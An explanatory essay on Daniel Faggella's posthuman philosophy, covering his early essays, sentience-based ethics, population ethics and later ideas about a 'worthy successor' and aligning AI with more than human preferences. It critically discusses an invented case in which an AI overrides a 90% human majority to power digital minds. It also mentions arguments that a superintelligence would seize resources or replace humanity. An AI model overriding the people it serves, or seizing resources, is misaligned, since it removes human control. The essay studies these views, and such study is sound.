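# Daniel Faggella's early posthuman philosophy, from Sentient Potential to the worthy successor

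## Who is Daniel Faggella, and what was Sentient Potential?

Daniel Faggella is an American writer, interviewer and businessman who founded TechEmergence, an artificial intelligence (AI) research firm now called Emerj. In the 2010s he also wrote essays, gave talks and interviewed scientists and philosophers about technologies that might take minds beyond their present human limits, and he wrote for Sentient Potential, a website on the subject. He now argues that advanced AI should be a "worthy successor" to humanity, meaning an intelligence so capable and valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His early work starts instead with brain implants and smart glasses, and how they might affect the people who use them.

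### The terms

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pleasure and pain. It is distinct from intelligence. A chess program can beat any human player, but few people suppose that it enjoys winning. A mouse can feel a pinch even though it cannot play chess. In his early writing, Faggella uses "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably.

Moral value is what makes something count for its own sake when we decide what to do. A wheelchair matters because of the person who uses it, and that person matters for their own sake. Faggella leans toward the view that sentience is the only source of moral value, but this is a substantive claim that does not follow from the definitions.

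Transhumanism is the view that people should be free, or encouraged, to extend human capacities with technology. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the word to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who hoped that the human species would transcend itself and wrote about inner life, hardly at all about machines. A movement formed in California in the 1980s among people interested in space, computing and cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of later revival). The World Transhumanist Association followed in 1998. Farman finds that transhumanists tell two stories at once. In one, they are heirs of the Enlightenment, improving human life with tools as people always have. In the other, machine intelligence takes over and makes humans obsolete. Both stories appear in Faggella's *Why Augmentation Isn't So "Far Out"* (2013), which discusses implants for people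 and making human-level consciousness "with circuitry alone".

A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or built by them, whose capacities far exceed the human range. The philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, puts the transhuman in between, as an intermediate form that already exceeds human capacities and belongs to the posthuman's development. The posthuman transition is the passage from a world led by humans to one led by posthuman minds. Faggella's early vocabulary was looser than this. In 2013 he wrote of a "transition to transhumanism", which uses the name of the view for the condition it recommends. (Academic "posthumanism" is mostly a different thing, a critique of the idea that humans stand apart from nature and master it.)

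In his 2013 essays, Faggella was concerned with how people would release mind-altering technologies into the world, and whether enough kinds of experts would be involved. The essays do not use the word "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the aims it ought to pursue. Most writers take those to be human aims.

### From positive psychology to TechEmergence

Faggella comes from Wakefield, Rhode Island. He earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Rhode Island in 2010 and a master's in positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well, at the University of Pennsylvania in 2011. According to a current biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A.*, he studied there under Martin Seligman and wrote his thesis on how people acquire skills. He also won a national title in Brazilian jiu-jitsu in 2011. His thesis research grew into Science of Skill, an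 online business that taught self-defence. He sold it in February 2017 for more than a million dollars and put the money into TechEmergence, so he did not have to rely on institutional investors.

Emerj's own page, *Daniel Faggella*, dates his change of direction to the end of 2012. He had come to think that further developments in intelligence and sentience would need AI and neuroscience, and that new models of thinking about the mind would not be enough. The page also says he finished a degree in "cognitive science" that year. The author notes under his 2013 essays instead name Pennsylvania's programme in applied positive psychology, and they are more reliable because they were written much closer to the event.

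Sources also disagree by a year on when TechEmergence began. The Lifeboat Foundation gives 2012, while the profile published with a 2015 reprint of his talk *Tinkering with Consciousness* gives 2013. His podcast started in 2013, so the later date may refer to the podcast and the earlier one to the firm, though this is a guess. The firm became a market research business that studies what companies earn from their spending on AI. Faggella ran it as chief executive from 2018 to 2025 and remains its strategic advisor.

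He also joined the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to the transhumanist movement. In June 2015, IEET (2015) named him one of seventeen members of a new Advisory Board, a "supportive group" meant to promote the institute's mission and expand its community. The board included marketers and artists as well as scientists and AI philosophers. His membership strongly suggests where his sympathies lay, but it is weak evidence of scholarly standing. IEET now lists him as a Fellow, alongside the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce and Douglas Rushkoff, author of the book and podcast *Team Human*.

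### What Sentient Potential was for

The Lifeboat Foundation's early, undated biography, *Daniel G. Faggella, MA*, contains the fullest statement of the website's purpose. The site took an interdisciplinary approach to "moving beyond human potential". Its interviews covered moral philosophy, artificial intelligence, psychology and biotechnology, and were meant to contribute to a conversation about "determining and moving towards the most beneficial transition beyond present human potential".

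That phrase involves two tasks, working out which transition would be best and bringing it about. On this reading, the choice of fields makes sense, because biotechnology and AI bear on what people could build, while moral philosophy and psychology bear on what would be worth building and what it would be like to live with. An interviewer who talked to both groups could at least show engineers that listing possible implants doesn't tell them which are best, and show philosophers that the mind they rank highest may be impossible to make.

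The phrase also seems to leave out the option of staying as we are, because it asks for the best transition beyond present human potential. Faggella was more open in *Would Technological "Enhancement" Make Us More, or Less, Human?* (2013), where he called whether to surpass biology "a continuing question" that would inevitably produce disagreement.

Sentient Potential was running by May 2013, when the author note under Faggella's first essay of that year directed readers to it for his articles and his interviews with philosophers and other experts. By August the note listed two sites, TechEmergence for emerging technology and startup businesses, and Sentient Potential for the articles and interviews. The 2015 profile does not mention Sentient Potential. It describes interviews with "leading researchers and corporate executives" on brain-computer interfaces, general AI, biotechnology and virtual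 reality, which suggests that the project had by then moved under the TechEmergence name. Faggella kept his older, less commercial interests, and the writer behind Techgnosis' *Techgnostic Reflections Today* went on his podcast to discuss spiritual machines.

Several interview articles that he published on other sites show how the method worked. In *The Case of the Conscious Machine*, his interviewee suggests that ethics is probably universal and that there is some logic in valuing different levels of consciousness differently. The interviewee also says that human morality is biased towards the people and things we hold dear, and that it is probably parochial "for a reason". For a 2015 piece on Singularity Weblog, a futurist website, Faggella talked to Nayef Al-Rodhan about the motives that will drive transhumanism. In *Can Technology Help Fine-Tune Your Happiness?* (2016), he interviewed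 Ofer Leidner, a co-founder of the company Happify, who believed that phone games can make people happier. Because these articles report other people's opinions, they show which questions Faggella thought worth asking, but not necessarily what he believed.

In the 2015 profile, Faggella made his case for proceeding by conversation. He identified as neither an optimist nor a pessimist, and he compared enhancement with environmentalism and human rights, grand causes in which the best odds come from a well-intended, open-minded and interdisciplinary global discussion. The comparison is shaky because environmentalists and human rights campaigners mostly knew what they wanted and talked to win others over, while Faggella also wanted discussion to find the goal. A collection of expert interviews can widen the range of answers, but nobody can choose among them until someone defines "beneficial",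 which the statement of purpose doesn't do.

### The early works

Faggella's book from this period is *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism*, and its subtitle presents past thinkers as a lens on the future. The early Lifeboat Foundation biography lists it beside two manuals on beating larger opponents at jiu-jitsu, and Robohub's *Daniel Faggella* adds that Amazon sold it. Neither gives a date or describes any of the chapters. The subtitle suggests that Faggella read older thinkers for what they can tell us about a technological future, but it doesn't show which thinkers he chose or what he took from them, and his later essays are not a reliable guide to the book's contents.

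The datable works run from 2013 to 2016.

| Date | Work | What there is to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2013 | *Why Augmentation Isn't So "Far Out"* | Essay, full text |
| 13 August 2013 | *Would Technological "Enhancement" Make Us More, or Less, Human?* | Essay, full text |
| 8 December 2014 | *Tinkering with consciousness*, TEDx talk, Springfield (date of the video) | Published summary |
| 8 September 2015 | *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism*, on Singularity Weblog | Interview article |
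| 19 September 2016 | *Can Technology Help Fine-Tune Your Happiness?* | Interview article |
| Undated | *The Case of the Conscious Machine* | Interview article |
| Undated | *Explorations into the Philosophy of Transhumanism* | Title and subtitle |

IEET reposted the summary of the Springfield talk on 25 June 2015, so that year sometimes attaches to it. The Lifeboat Foundation lists further TEDx talks without dates, among them one with the title *What will we do when the robots can feel?*

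Faggella's two 2013 essays are the best evidence of what he himself thought while Sentient Potential was running. Both are mostly about whether enhancement will happen.

In the May essay, he argues that people adopt a device when it gets them something they want, however odd it looks at first. He admits he was once certain that nobody would put up with email anytime, anywhere, but four years later he was puzzled by a phone without it. He predicts that Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, will catch on if it proves useful enough, and that if it fails, another company will probably succeed soon after.

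Faggella concedes that putting the device inside the head is a bigger step. He suggests that a baby from 50,000 years ago, raised in a modern home, would have essentially the same faculties as we do. Tools have transformed our circumstances but not our faculties, which a memory implant would change. He expects the step anyway, because the motive is the same and because medicine will take it first, to treat blindness and paralysis.

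The concession weakens his argument, because the success of phones, which people can put away, doesn't show whether they will accept a permanent change to their own minds. He is inconsistent on that question, writing that acceptance of a merger with machines "isn't something we can be sure about either way", but a few paragraphs later that enhancement "will be inevitable".

In the August essay, Faggella argues that competition will drive enhancement, which is a better reason to expect it than the appeal of gadgets. Engineers already build exoskeletons for weak limbs. If the same machines doubled what a warehouse worker could do, a business could halve its crew, and its rivals would be under pressure to do the same. If a pill let the workers in one industry sleep only thirty minutes a night, other companies would follow. This reason is also more worrying, since a worker who takes the pill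 to keep a job is hardly free in the way that transhumanists promise. Faggella predicts this pressure but does not ask whether it is fair.

Some people fear that enhancement would make them into something like a vacuum cleaner. Faggella replies that they are picturing today's machines, and that an implant might make a person more creative, better at languages or richer in feeling. This is a fair answer to the comparison. He also admits that there are viable reasons to question moving our "selves" into any other "shell", but he doesn't explore them.

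Other people doubt that such things are possible. In reply, he cites flight, the moon landing and the four-minute mile, all of which once seemed impossible. He adds the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", under which the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year. But he lists only successes, so his examples don't show how often doubters were right. Cheaper computing also doesn't show that a chip could deepen anyone's emotional life. His nearest evidence is Feelix Growing, a European project whose robots responded to people with modelled fear or joy, but that project concerned robots' behaviour rather than human emotion.

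Both essays stop short of telling readers to go ahead. In August he asks for fascination instead of repulsion, and warns against a "dogmatic 'no'". In May he calls it "misguided, naive and dangerous" to point in any one direction as the answer, and asks for each technology to be released carefully and collaboratively. The stakes he describes there go well beyond smart glasses, to senses and thought expanded to millions of times their present reach and trillions of conscious minds living inside computers. He calls "tinkering" with consciousness "the ultimate moral precipice". He used the word "tinkering" again in the title of the Springfield talk, and the argument in the talk's summary depends on one premise, that nothing matters outside conscious awareness.

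## Why did he think that expanding sentience matters morally?

Faggella thought that expanding sentience matters because he suspected that nothing matters without it. In the summary of his 2014 Springfield talk, he treats consciousness as the basis of moral relevance, expects it to become "malleable, accessible, expandable", and asks whether tinkering with it isn't worth a global conversation.

A flood is bad because of what it does to people and animals, and on a planet with no minds it wouldn't be bad for anyone. If all importance comes from experience in this way, a dam affects what matters only indirectly, by changing one of the many things that shape experience, while a brain implant may alter experience itself.

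Technology could change how much value the world contains, of what kinds, and in whose lives, without changing morality itself. An electrode that relieves pain, for example, reduces how much pain there is, but pain remains just as bad. Such changes could also matter morally without being good, as wars do.

### The talk's three examples

The summary first mentions paralysed people who answer emails with a chip in the brain. Hertling (2010), in *Brain computer interface presentation notes from SXSWi 2010*, describes an earlier case in which Matt Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, could play a computer game through an implanted chip. The chip picks up signals from the brain, and a computer turns them into commands. This may transform someone's life by letting them do more, much as a telephone might, but it doesn't obviously change what they are capable of feeling.

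Electrodes for severe depression fit the argument better because they are meant to act directly on well-being and joy. But it is unclear who should judge the result, because a patient who reports that life is good again does so in a mood that the electrodes helped to produce. This is hardly a worry for depression, since the patient wanted relief beforehand. It would be more of a worry for a healthy person who got an implant, came to want quite different things, and then approved of the change.

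The last example is the replacement of parts of mammalian brains with digital devices. The summary names no experiment, but Hertling's notes mention an artificial hippocampus for rats (the hippocampus helps form memories). Such a device could show that electronics can do some of the work of brain tissue, but not whether they contribute anything to the rat's experience, because a rat can't report what it experiences. Faggella's hopes for conscious minds made of circuitry depend on whether electronics can contribute to experience.

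So only the depression treatment clearly aims to change experience, and even that treats a disorder. None of the three takes anyone beyond the human range.

### From repair to enhancement

Faggella's essay of August 2013 tries to close that gap. He predicts that medical devices, such as eye trackers for people who cannot speak, will spread beyond the clinic. This prediction also suggests a moral argument that he doesn't spell out. If restoring someone's hearing is good because of the experiences it gives them, then giving them new experiences beyond the normal range should be good for the same reason, and the line between treatment and enhancement doesn't matter morally in itself.

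In his title, he asks whether enhancement would make us more human or less. He never quite answers, though his examples suggest "more". Most of the upgrades he imagines, such as an implant that would make a person more sensitive to beauty or let them feel courageous at will, expand what people already value in human life. He expects the debate to be mainly about which parts of our biological nature we want to keep and which to surpass.

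He mostly asks whether readers would turn such upgrades down, assuming no bad side effects. Their answers are good evidence of whether an upgrade would appeal to them, but poor evidence of whether anyone has a duty to provide it. The question also doesn't help us decide whether to create new minds, because a mind that doesn't exist yet has no wishes to consult.

### What he took from Nayef Al-Rodhan

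In 2015, Faggella interviewed Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and neuroscientist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Most of the claims in Faggella's two articles about the conversation are Al-Rodhan's.

Faggella (2015) reports in *The 5 Ps that Will Drive Transhumanism* that Al-Rodhan thinks man is "an emotional, amoral, egoist" whose moral compass follows perceived self-interest. In his view, five motives drive everyone: power, pride, profit, pleasure and permanence, by which he means long life. He finds it ironic that human nature will drive us to change human nature, and he has no doubt that people will "mess with" the brain. In *Transdisciplinary philosophy and public policy*, Al-Rodhan (2023) still called the emergence of enhanced humans "unstoppable" and wanted urgent regulation.

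The second article, the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Imminence of Transhuman Technologies* (2015), gives his forecasts. He expected drugs to enhance cognition first, considered implantable chips an equally immediate concern, and thought brain-machine interfaces were more than a decade away. He wanted governments to lead on oversight and thought they had about ten years to do so.

Faggella writes that Al-Rodhan's view of human nature "seems to make a lot of sense" because it bridges the rational and the emotional, and he finds it a helpful frame for debating technologies that stir up deep hopes and fears. He took from Al-Rodhan an explanation of why people will want enhancement, but not an argument that enhancement would be good.

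If anything, the account weakens Faggella's case. Only one of the five motives, pleasure, is directly about how life feels. Al-Rodhan's example is the military, which changed soldiers' consciousness for the sake of power. It tried to make them less emotional and less in need of sleep, and some came home addicted to what they had taken. Faggella hoped for a well-intended global conversation, but that would be difficult to have with amoral egoists.

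### The argument in steps

The talk's argument has five steps. The wording here is a reconstruction.

1. Nothing matters outside conscious awareness.
2. Technology can change consciousness, and may soon change it far more deeply.
3. So technology can change the source of everything that matters.
4. Before anyone makes a change of that kind, people from many fields should discuss it openly.
5. So changes to consciousness deserve wide, open discussion.

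The argument for this modest conclusion is good, and it would hold even with a much weaker first premise. Someone who thinks that friendship or justice also matters for its own sake can still agree that experience matters a great deal, and that people shouldn't alter it carelessly. The main drawback of discussion is delay, which can harm a depressed patient waiting for treatment, but Faggella doesn't ask anyone to stop work during the discussion.

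He still held this view after his business turned to other work. On Emerj's website, he explains that decision support for executives is a business and "dealing in ethics is not", but adds that the moral cause of a global conversation about tinkering with consciousness remains just as real.

A much stronger conclusion is that we ought to create more sentience, or richer sentience. Faggella's essays and the summary of his talk don't assert it, though his talk of steps "forward" beyond the human leans that way. To get there, he would need at least four more premises:

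6. More experience, or richer experience, is better, other things being equal.
7. The good in a new mind's life is a reason to create that mind, and we may add it to the good in other lives.
8. Expansion would bring more good experience than bad.
9. Nothing that we owe to existing beings stands in the way.

None of these follows from the claim that nothing matters outside conscious awareness. *What is sentience?* divides inquiry into the moral significance of sentience into two stages, and the first covers only whether sentient beings should receive moral consideration at all. Someone can hold that every sentient being counts morally and still deny that there should be more of them.

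Richer experience also may not always be better. Hearing a thousand times sharper than ours might be agony in a city. And if richer experience does make a being more important, humans may not remain the most important beings. Schwitzgebel points out in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that people often rank humans above other animals because human pleasures and pains are richer. By the same reasoning, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much greater moral weight than a human.

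That challenges the last premise, about what we owe to those already here. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2025 review essay by Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, raises the worry that if sentience is central to moral standing, the combined interests of insects or AI systems might outweigh those of humans. A defender of expansion could reasonably reply that people have rights that no total of others' interests can override. But someone who thinks that only experience matters must then explain where those rights come from.

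### Ten billion minds or one billion

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Faggella's. Suppose we can measure how well a life goes on a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The first world has 10 billion minds at welfare 1, so their lives are barely good. The second has 1 billion minds at welfare 20, and the third has 30 billion minds at welfare 1.

| World | Minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
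|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion | 1 |
| Second | 1 billion | 20 | 20 billion | 20 |
| Third | 30 billion | 1 | 30 billion | 1 |

The second world has twice the total welfare of the first. This makes it better only if we may add up welfare across different populations and rank worlds by their totals. We also need a common scale on which a posthuman's 20 is twenty times a human's 1, and nobody knows how to construct such a scale.

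Anyone who ranks worlds by their totals must also prefer the third world to the second. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2026) explains that if total welfare is what matters, a large number of lives barely worth living may be better than a small number of very good ones. So "more sentience" and "richer sentience" can conflict, and a person who wants both has to say how much of one to give up for the other.

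Ranking by averages avoids that result, but it has the odd implication that adding a billion minds at welfare 19 to the second world would make it worse, even though all of them would have excellent lives and nobody else would lose anything.

Neither method measures how evenly the total is shared. If half of the billion minds in the second world lived at 39 and the other half at 1, the total and the average would not change. In *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality*, Al-Rodhan (2025) fears roughly that split if technology greatly lengthens some lives.

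### Making beings happy and making happy beings

Many people think we are morally required to make beings happy, but not to create more happy beings. On this view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. A child who is never conceived misses nothing, because that child never exists.

Whether the second world is better depends on how it comes about. Suppose that a billion people live at welfare 1 and an implant raises each of them to 20. They all gain, so the objection doesn't apply. Now suppose that 10 billion people at welfare 1 die out to make room for a billion new minds at welfare 20. The total doubles, but 10 billion people have lost their lives and nobody who existed beforehand is better off.

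Faggella's 2013 essays don't distinguish between these cases. The implants for memory and mood are for people who already exist, while the trillions of minds living inside computers would mostly be new. The objection doesn't affect the argument for the implants, but it removes most of the argument for the computer minds.

The best reply starts with the case of a mind that would only ever suffer. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create one, although nobody exists beforehand for whom this would be worse. So the welfare of possible beings must count somehow, and if their misery is a reason against creating them, why isn't their happiness a reason in favour?

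It's a strong reply, but it doesn't quite establish a duty to create happy minds. A miserable mind has a complaint against whoever made it, whereas nobody exists to have a complaint when a happy mind isn't made. The objector can therefore accept that happy new lives are good and still deny that we wrong anyone by not creating them.

### More sentience, more suffering

A being that can feel more can also suffer more. Suppose nine tenths of the minds in the second world live at welfare 20 and the rest at minus 80. The happy minds add 18 billion and the others subtract 8 billion, for a total of 10 billion. The first world has the same total, but nobody's life there is bad overall. If preventing suffering matters even slightly more than adding happiness, the first world is now better.

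Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, argue that many sentient beings already suffer serious harm because people give them no moral consideration, and that a potentially astronomical number could be harmed in the same way in the future. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, argue that the design of DishBrain, a system that connects living brain cells in a dish to a computer, may risk causing artificial suffering. They call for caution in proportion to that risk.

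Defenders of expansion can answer that the technology that expands experience could also improve it. Electrodes for depression are meant to reduce suffering, and Faggella imagined implants that would let people manage their own emotions. Some transhumanists, known as abolitionists, want to use technology to end suffering in all sentient beings.

If that worked, the objection would lose most of its force. But Al-Rodhan's soldiers show that the person who controls the dial may not be the person who feels the result, and a mind running on someone else's computer would have even less control. The reply supports multiplying minds only after people have learned to prevent suffering and to protect those who might suffer.

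### Is experience the only thing of value?

"Nothing matters outside conscious awareness" can mean that only conscious beings matter for their own sake, or that nothing is good or bad except how experience feels. The difference shows in the case of a man whose friends secretly despise him but who never finds out. If only how experience feels matters, nothing is wrong with his life, but if conscious beings matter, something may be very wrong with it, because he cares about having real friends.

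The case for sentience mostly supports the claim about which beings count morally. As Delon lays out the case in *Agential value*, moral status protects interests, and a being has interests only if things can go well or badly for it. That requires a point of view, which only sentient beings have. A cat has a point of view, unlike a cat food dispenser. The argument leaves open what makes sentient beings' lives go well.

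Even the capacity for pleasure and pain may not be essential to moral status. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, holds that only conscious beings have moral status, but that they need not be able to feel pleasure or suffering. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, notes that many others think consciousness matters morally only if it includes such feelings. The dispute affects whether Faggella's wider senses and faster thought would be valuable in themselves. If only pleasure and suffering count, a mind that perceives a million times more is no better off unless it enjoys what it perceives.

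Matt Frohlich argued against happiness as the sole aim on the same futurist blog that carried Faggella's essays. In *Transhumanism Needs to Establish a Meaning to Life* (2015), he recalls Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are conditioned and drugged into contentment. They don't suffer, so their society would be nearly perfect if pleasant feelings were all that mattered. But their art is shallow, their relationships are superficial, and they have no real freedom.

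The best reply is that freedom and meaning matter because they matter to conscious beings. That seems right, since nobody thinks an empty planet needs more freedom, and it saves the claim that only conscious beings count. But it also means that a world full of blissful minds could still lack much of what makes a life good.

A more radical objection is that some things without any experience might matter morally. *On the moral patiency of non-sentient beings (part 1)* treats agency and values as more fundamental than consciousness, since a being could have goals and make choices without feeling anything. Part of its case is that recognising such agents would help to avoid conflict and allow cooperation. Those are good reasons to bargain with a powerful agent that feels nothing, but they don't show that it matters for its own sake, because they would be equally good if it didn't.

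## What would it mean to align AI with more than human preferences?

Faggella's fullest account of the posthuman transition is *The International Governance of AI*, which he wrote several years after Sentient Potential, following Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019. He presents the essay as a formal version of a call he had been making since 2013, that humanity should decide together what to turn itself into and how to get there without violent conflict. This is his own later description of his early work, but the 2013 essays and the Springfield talk do ask for open discussion. In 2013 he described businesses competing for productive workers, whereas in this essay he worries mainly about rivalry between the United States and China.

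### The posthuman transition

Faggella describes two routes out of a world led by humans. People may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, which then becomes far more powerful than they are, or they may enhance their own brains through neural interfaces. He expected both to become viable around 2040 to 2060. On either route, the beings who decide what comes next would no longer be human in the sense we know, so he calls the direction of posthuman intelligence the most important thing conceivable so far.

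Faggella's moral premise here is wider than the one in the Springfield talk, where nothing mattered outside conscious awareness. He now writes that humans are valuable because of their rich consciousness and their ability to understand and create. He doesn't say whether understanding would still be valuable in a machine that felt nothing.

He thought the discussion had to be worldwide because the default is an arms race, and a country that holds back alone may let its rival win. So he proposed an international body that would keep a "map" of the futures people want to reach or avoid, set rules for the technology, and catch anyone who stockpiles it in secret. Planning would work backwards from distant goals to acceptable scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years, then for the next 20 to 60, and finally to present policies.

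It seems odd to start with distant goals, because they are the hardest part to agree on. Faggella himself says that agreement on these "North Star goals" is probably impossible, and he tells readers to accept that morality has no universal "right". It would probably be easier to start with the futures everyone wants to avoid, since governments that disagree about which minds should exist in 2200 might still agree that they don't want a war over it.

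### From competition to extinction

In older writing, a "friendly AI" is a very capable AI that reliably acts for the good of humans. In his essay *Arguments Against Friendly AI*, Faggella disputes that advanced machines would be benevolent and argues that competition could lead to human extinction.

People have defended that idea in several ways. According to *Friendly artificial intelligence*, some philosophers claim that any truly rational agent will naturally be benevolent, which would make safeguards unnecessary or even harmful. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a discussion of the ideas of the AI researcher davidad, includes a related prediction that independent minds will discover and broadly accept principles that value consciousness, compassion and the relief of suffering.

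Both arguments move too quickly from knowing what is right to caring about it. A swindler may understand why fraud is wrong, and more intelligence would only make him better at fraud. A machine could also be dangerous without being hostile. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argue that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal would want to take the resources that humans depend on. Even a machine that cared only about proving theorems would benefit from more electricity. They add that we might be no more able to negotiate with such a machine than chimpanzees are with us.

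In the governance essay, Faggella starts with people rather than machines. He takes from Al-Rodhan the view that people always act in their own interest, and infers that states and companies will seek power that no rival can challenge. They will race to get AGI and enhanced minds, which could give them that power. The race might lead to a war with autonomous, biological and nuclear weapons, which might kill everyone.

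He also describes a slower path that needs no war. He argues that every species eventually dies out or evolves into something else, and that technology is a sped-up kind of evolution that people can slow down and guide but cannot stop. So given enough time, the most intelligent beings will not be human. This conclusion is weaker than it seems, because "eventually" can mean millions of years, and a species can survive after another surpasses it in intelligence, as chimpanzees have. On TechTarget's podcast, however, Faggella predicted that humanity would most likely "fade out" soon after AGI arrived, and that we wouldn't have much control over how.

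Selfishness doesn't always produce a race, though. Suppose that two states each choose whether to race or hold back, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. Suppose that racing alone is dangerous too, because the leader may lose control of what it builds, and that this danger lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, but holding back is now the best response to a rival who holds back. Two entirely selfish states could then both hold back if each could see what the other was doing.

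This makes Faggella's proposal for monitoring more important than his hopes for human solidarity. It also makes his argument depend less on his bleak view of human nature than on whether inspectors could catch a cheat. He doubts they could, since "AI is just code" and is much easier to hide than a missile.

### Who said "cosmic alignment"?

A treaty might prevent a war without settling what the machines should aim at. "Cosmic alignment" is a recent name for one answer, though the phrase doesn't appear to be Faggella's. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarises a WIRED report on a symposium he organised in San Francisco, credits the phrase to Ginevra Davis, who has written for the magazine Palladium. Faggella's own phrase in the governance essay is "the trajectory of intelligence".

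The idea is to align AI with values wider than human preferences. Tangermann reports in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* that speakers at the symposium talked about AI seeking deeper, universal values that humanity hasn't yet had access to, and that Faggella likewise called for a search for undiscovered value. He clearly shared the idea, though someone else named it.

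"Wider" can mean that the AI should consider more beings, such as animals and digital minds, or that it should look for kinds of value that no human has thought of. Someone could easily accept the first and reject the second, because caring about a pig's pain only extends a value we already have.

Bostrom's "cosmic host" sounds similar but is a different idea. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) considers whether a very large universe, or many universes, might contain other advanced civilisations. The host is whatever beings have influence on a cosmic scale, and a new AI might have reason to respect their norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that these beings could want very different things, although Bostrom's working assumption is that their preferences overlap enough to combine. Such norms depend on what powerful beings happen to want, which could be awful, so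 values worth discovering would have to be good for some other reason.

### Four targets and one case

Someone who wants to align an AI could choose at least four targets: what people want now, what they would want after careful reflection, the interests of all sentient beings, or the wider development of intelligence. All four often require the same action, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war.

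Aligning AI with human preferences and aligning it with more than those preferences would lead to different decisions in the following invented case. An AI manages the electricity of a country with 10 million people. One data centre runs a billion digital minds, which feel mild but constant distress because they get too little power. Giving them enough would end the distress but raise everybody's bills, and nine in ten people oppose it.

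An AI aligned with present human preferences leaves the minds as they are, because their distress counts only as far as people care about it, and most of these people don't care enough. An advantage of this target is that people need only ask one another to check whether the AI is meeting it.

Reflection might change the answer. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this target, "coherent extrapolated volition", is roughly what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. Voters who fully understood what the minds were going through might well agree to pay. If they didn't, the minds would have no further appeal, because the standard would still be what humans value. The result also depends on how the AI models reflection. It will probably get a different answer if it models people after a year of talking with the digital minds than after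 a year of focusing on their electricity bills.

Pearce has argued for "sentience-friendly" AI, which would serve the interests of everything that can feel. Suppose that each person loses 1 unit of welfare from the higher bills, and that each mind gains 0.1 from proper power. The people would lose 10 million units and the minds would gain 100 million, so an AI that adds up welfare would give the minds their power. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* raises a worry about this sort of calculation. If the AI isn't sure that the minds can feel, it can multiply their gain by the probability that they do. At 10%, the minds' expected gain equals the people's loss, and at any higher probability the AI favors the minds. The decision may therefore depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

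Pearce would reject this sum. On HedWeb, his website, he writes that preventing and ultimately abolishing experience "below hedonic zero", meaning experience that is bad overall, is all that ethically matters. Happiness only decides between options that are equal in suffering. If the minds really were suffering, their relief would come before the comfort of people whose lives stayed pleasant, however many people there were.

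But Pearce also regards "digital mind" as an oxymoron, according to Faggella's notes to his podcast *The Trajectory*. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because of phenomenal binding, which joins separate sensations, such as a colour and a sound, into one experience. If he is right, nobody in the data centre is suffering, and his AI would leave the power with the humans or use it to help animals. So two people could agree that an AI should serve all sentient beings and still give it opposite instructions.

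The development of intelligence is the hardest target to apply, because it isn't directly about what anyone wants or feels. If the digital minds were doing original science, the AI might give them more electricity. If they did better science while distressed, it might leave them distressed. If an unfeeling machine could design more capable successors than either group, the AI might take electricity from both and give it to that machine.

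### Is the development of intelligence a good standard?

Faggella hopes for blissful minds and more "sentient good", and he wants international order to bring broad benefits to humanity. He doesn't propose that an AI should pursue intelligence at any cost. Still, much of his language in the governance essay is about where intelligence is going, and several guests on his podcast have tried to describe that direction. According to Faggella's notes, the futurist John Smart thinks intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital thought.

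Even if Smart is right about the stages, it doesn't follow that later ones are better. Many diseases also develop through stages, and evolution has produced parasites as well as humans. If evolution's direction were good in itself, nobody would need to guide it. Faggella wants to guide it towards what "we believe is most beneficial", so he already relies on a standard that doesn't come from evolution.

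Another guest, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, is a more radical critic. As Faggella summarises him, Wolfram thinks that ideas such as goodness and suffering may not extend beyond the present human context. If so, an AI would have nothing beyond that context to align with. This seems too strong for suffering, since animals surely felt pain before humans existed. It is more plausible for "progress", which means little without a stated goal.

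The independent researcher Weaver Weinbaum argues that intelligence should expand the range of possible goals and values instead of optimising for fixed ones. This would avoid having to choose a final goal. But a wider range would include new kinds of cruelty as well as new kinds of art, and humans, at least at first, would have to decide which of the new goals to act on.

The search for undiscovered values has a similar difficulty. If people accept a new value from an AI only when it fits what they already believe, they haven't gone far beyond human values. If they accept whatever the AI proposes, they have no protection against a mistake. There is a middle way, because people sometimes learn to value things they once couldn't appreciate, such as difficult music, and can usually explain afterwards what they had been missing. An AI could try to teach people in the same gradual way, but a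 very persuasive one could probably also lead them, one reasonable step at a time, to something false.

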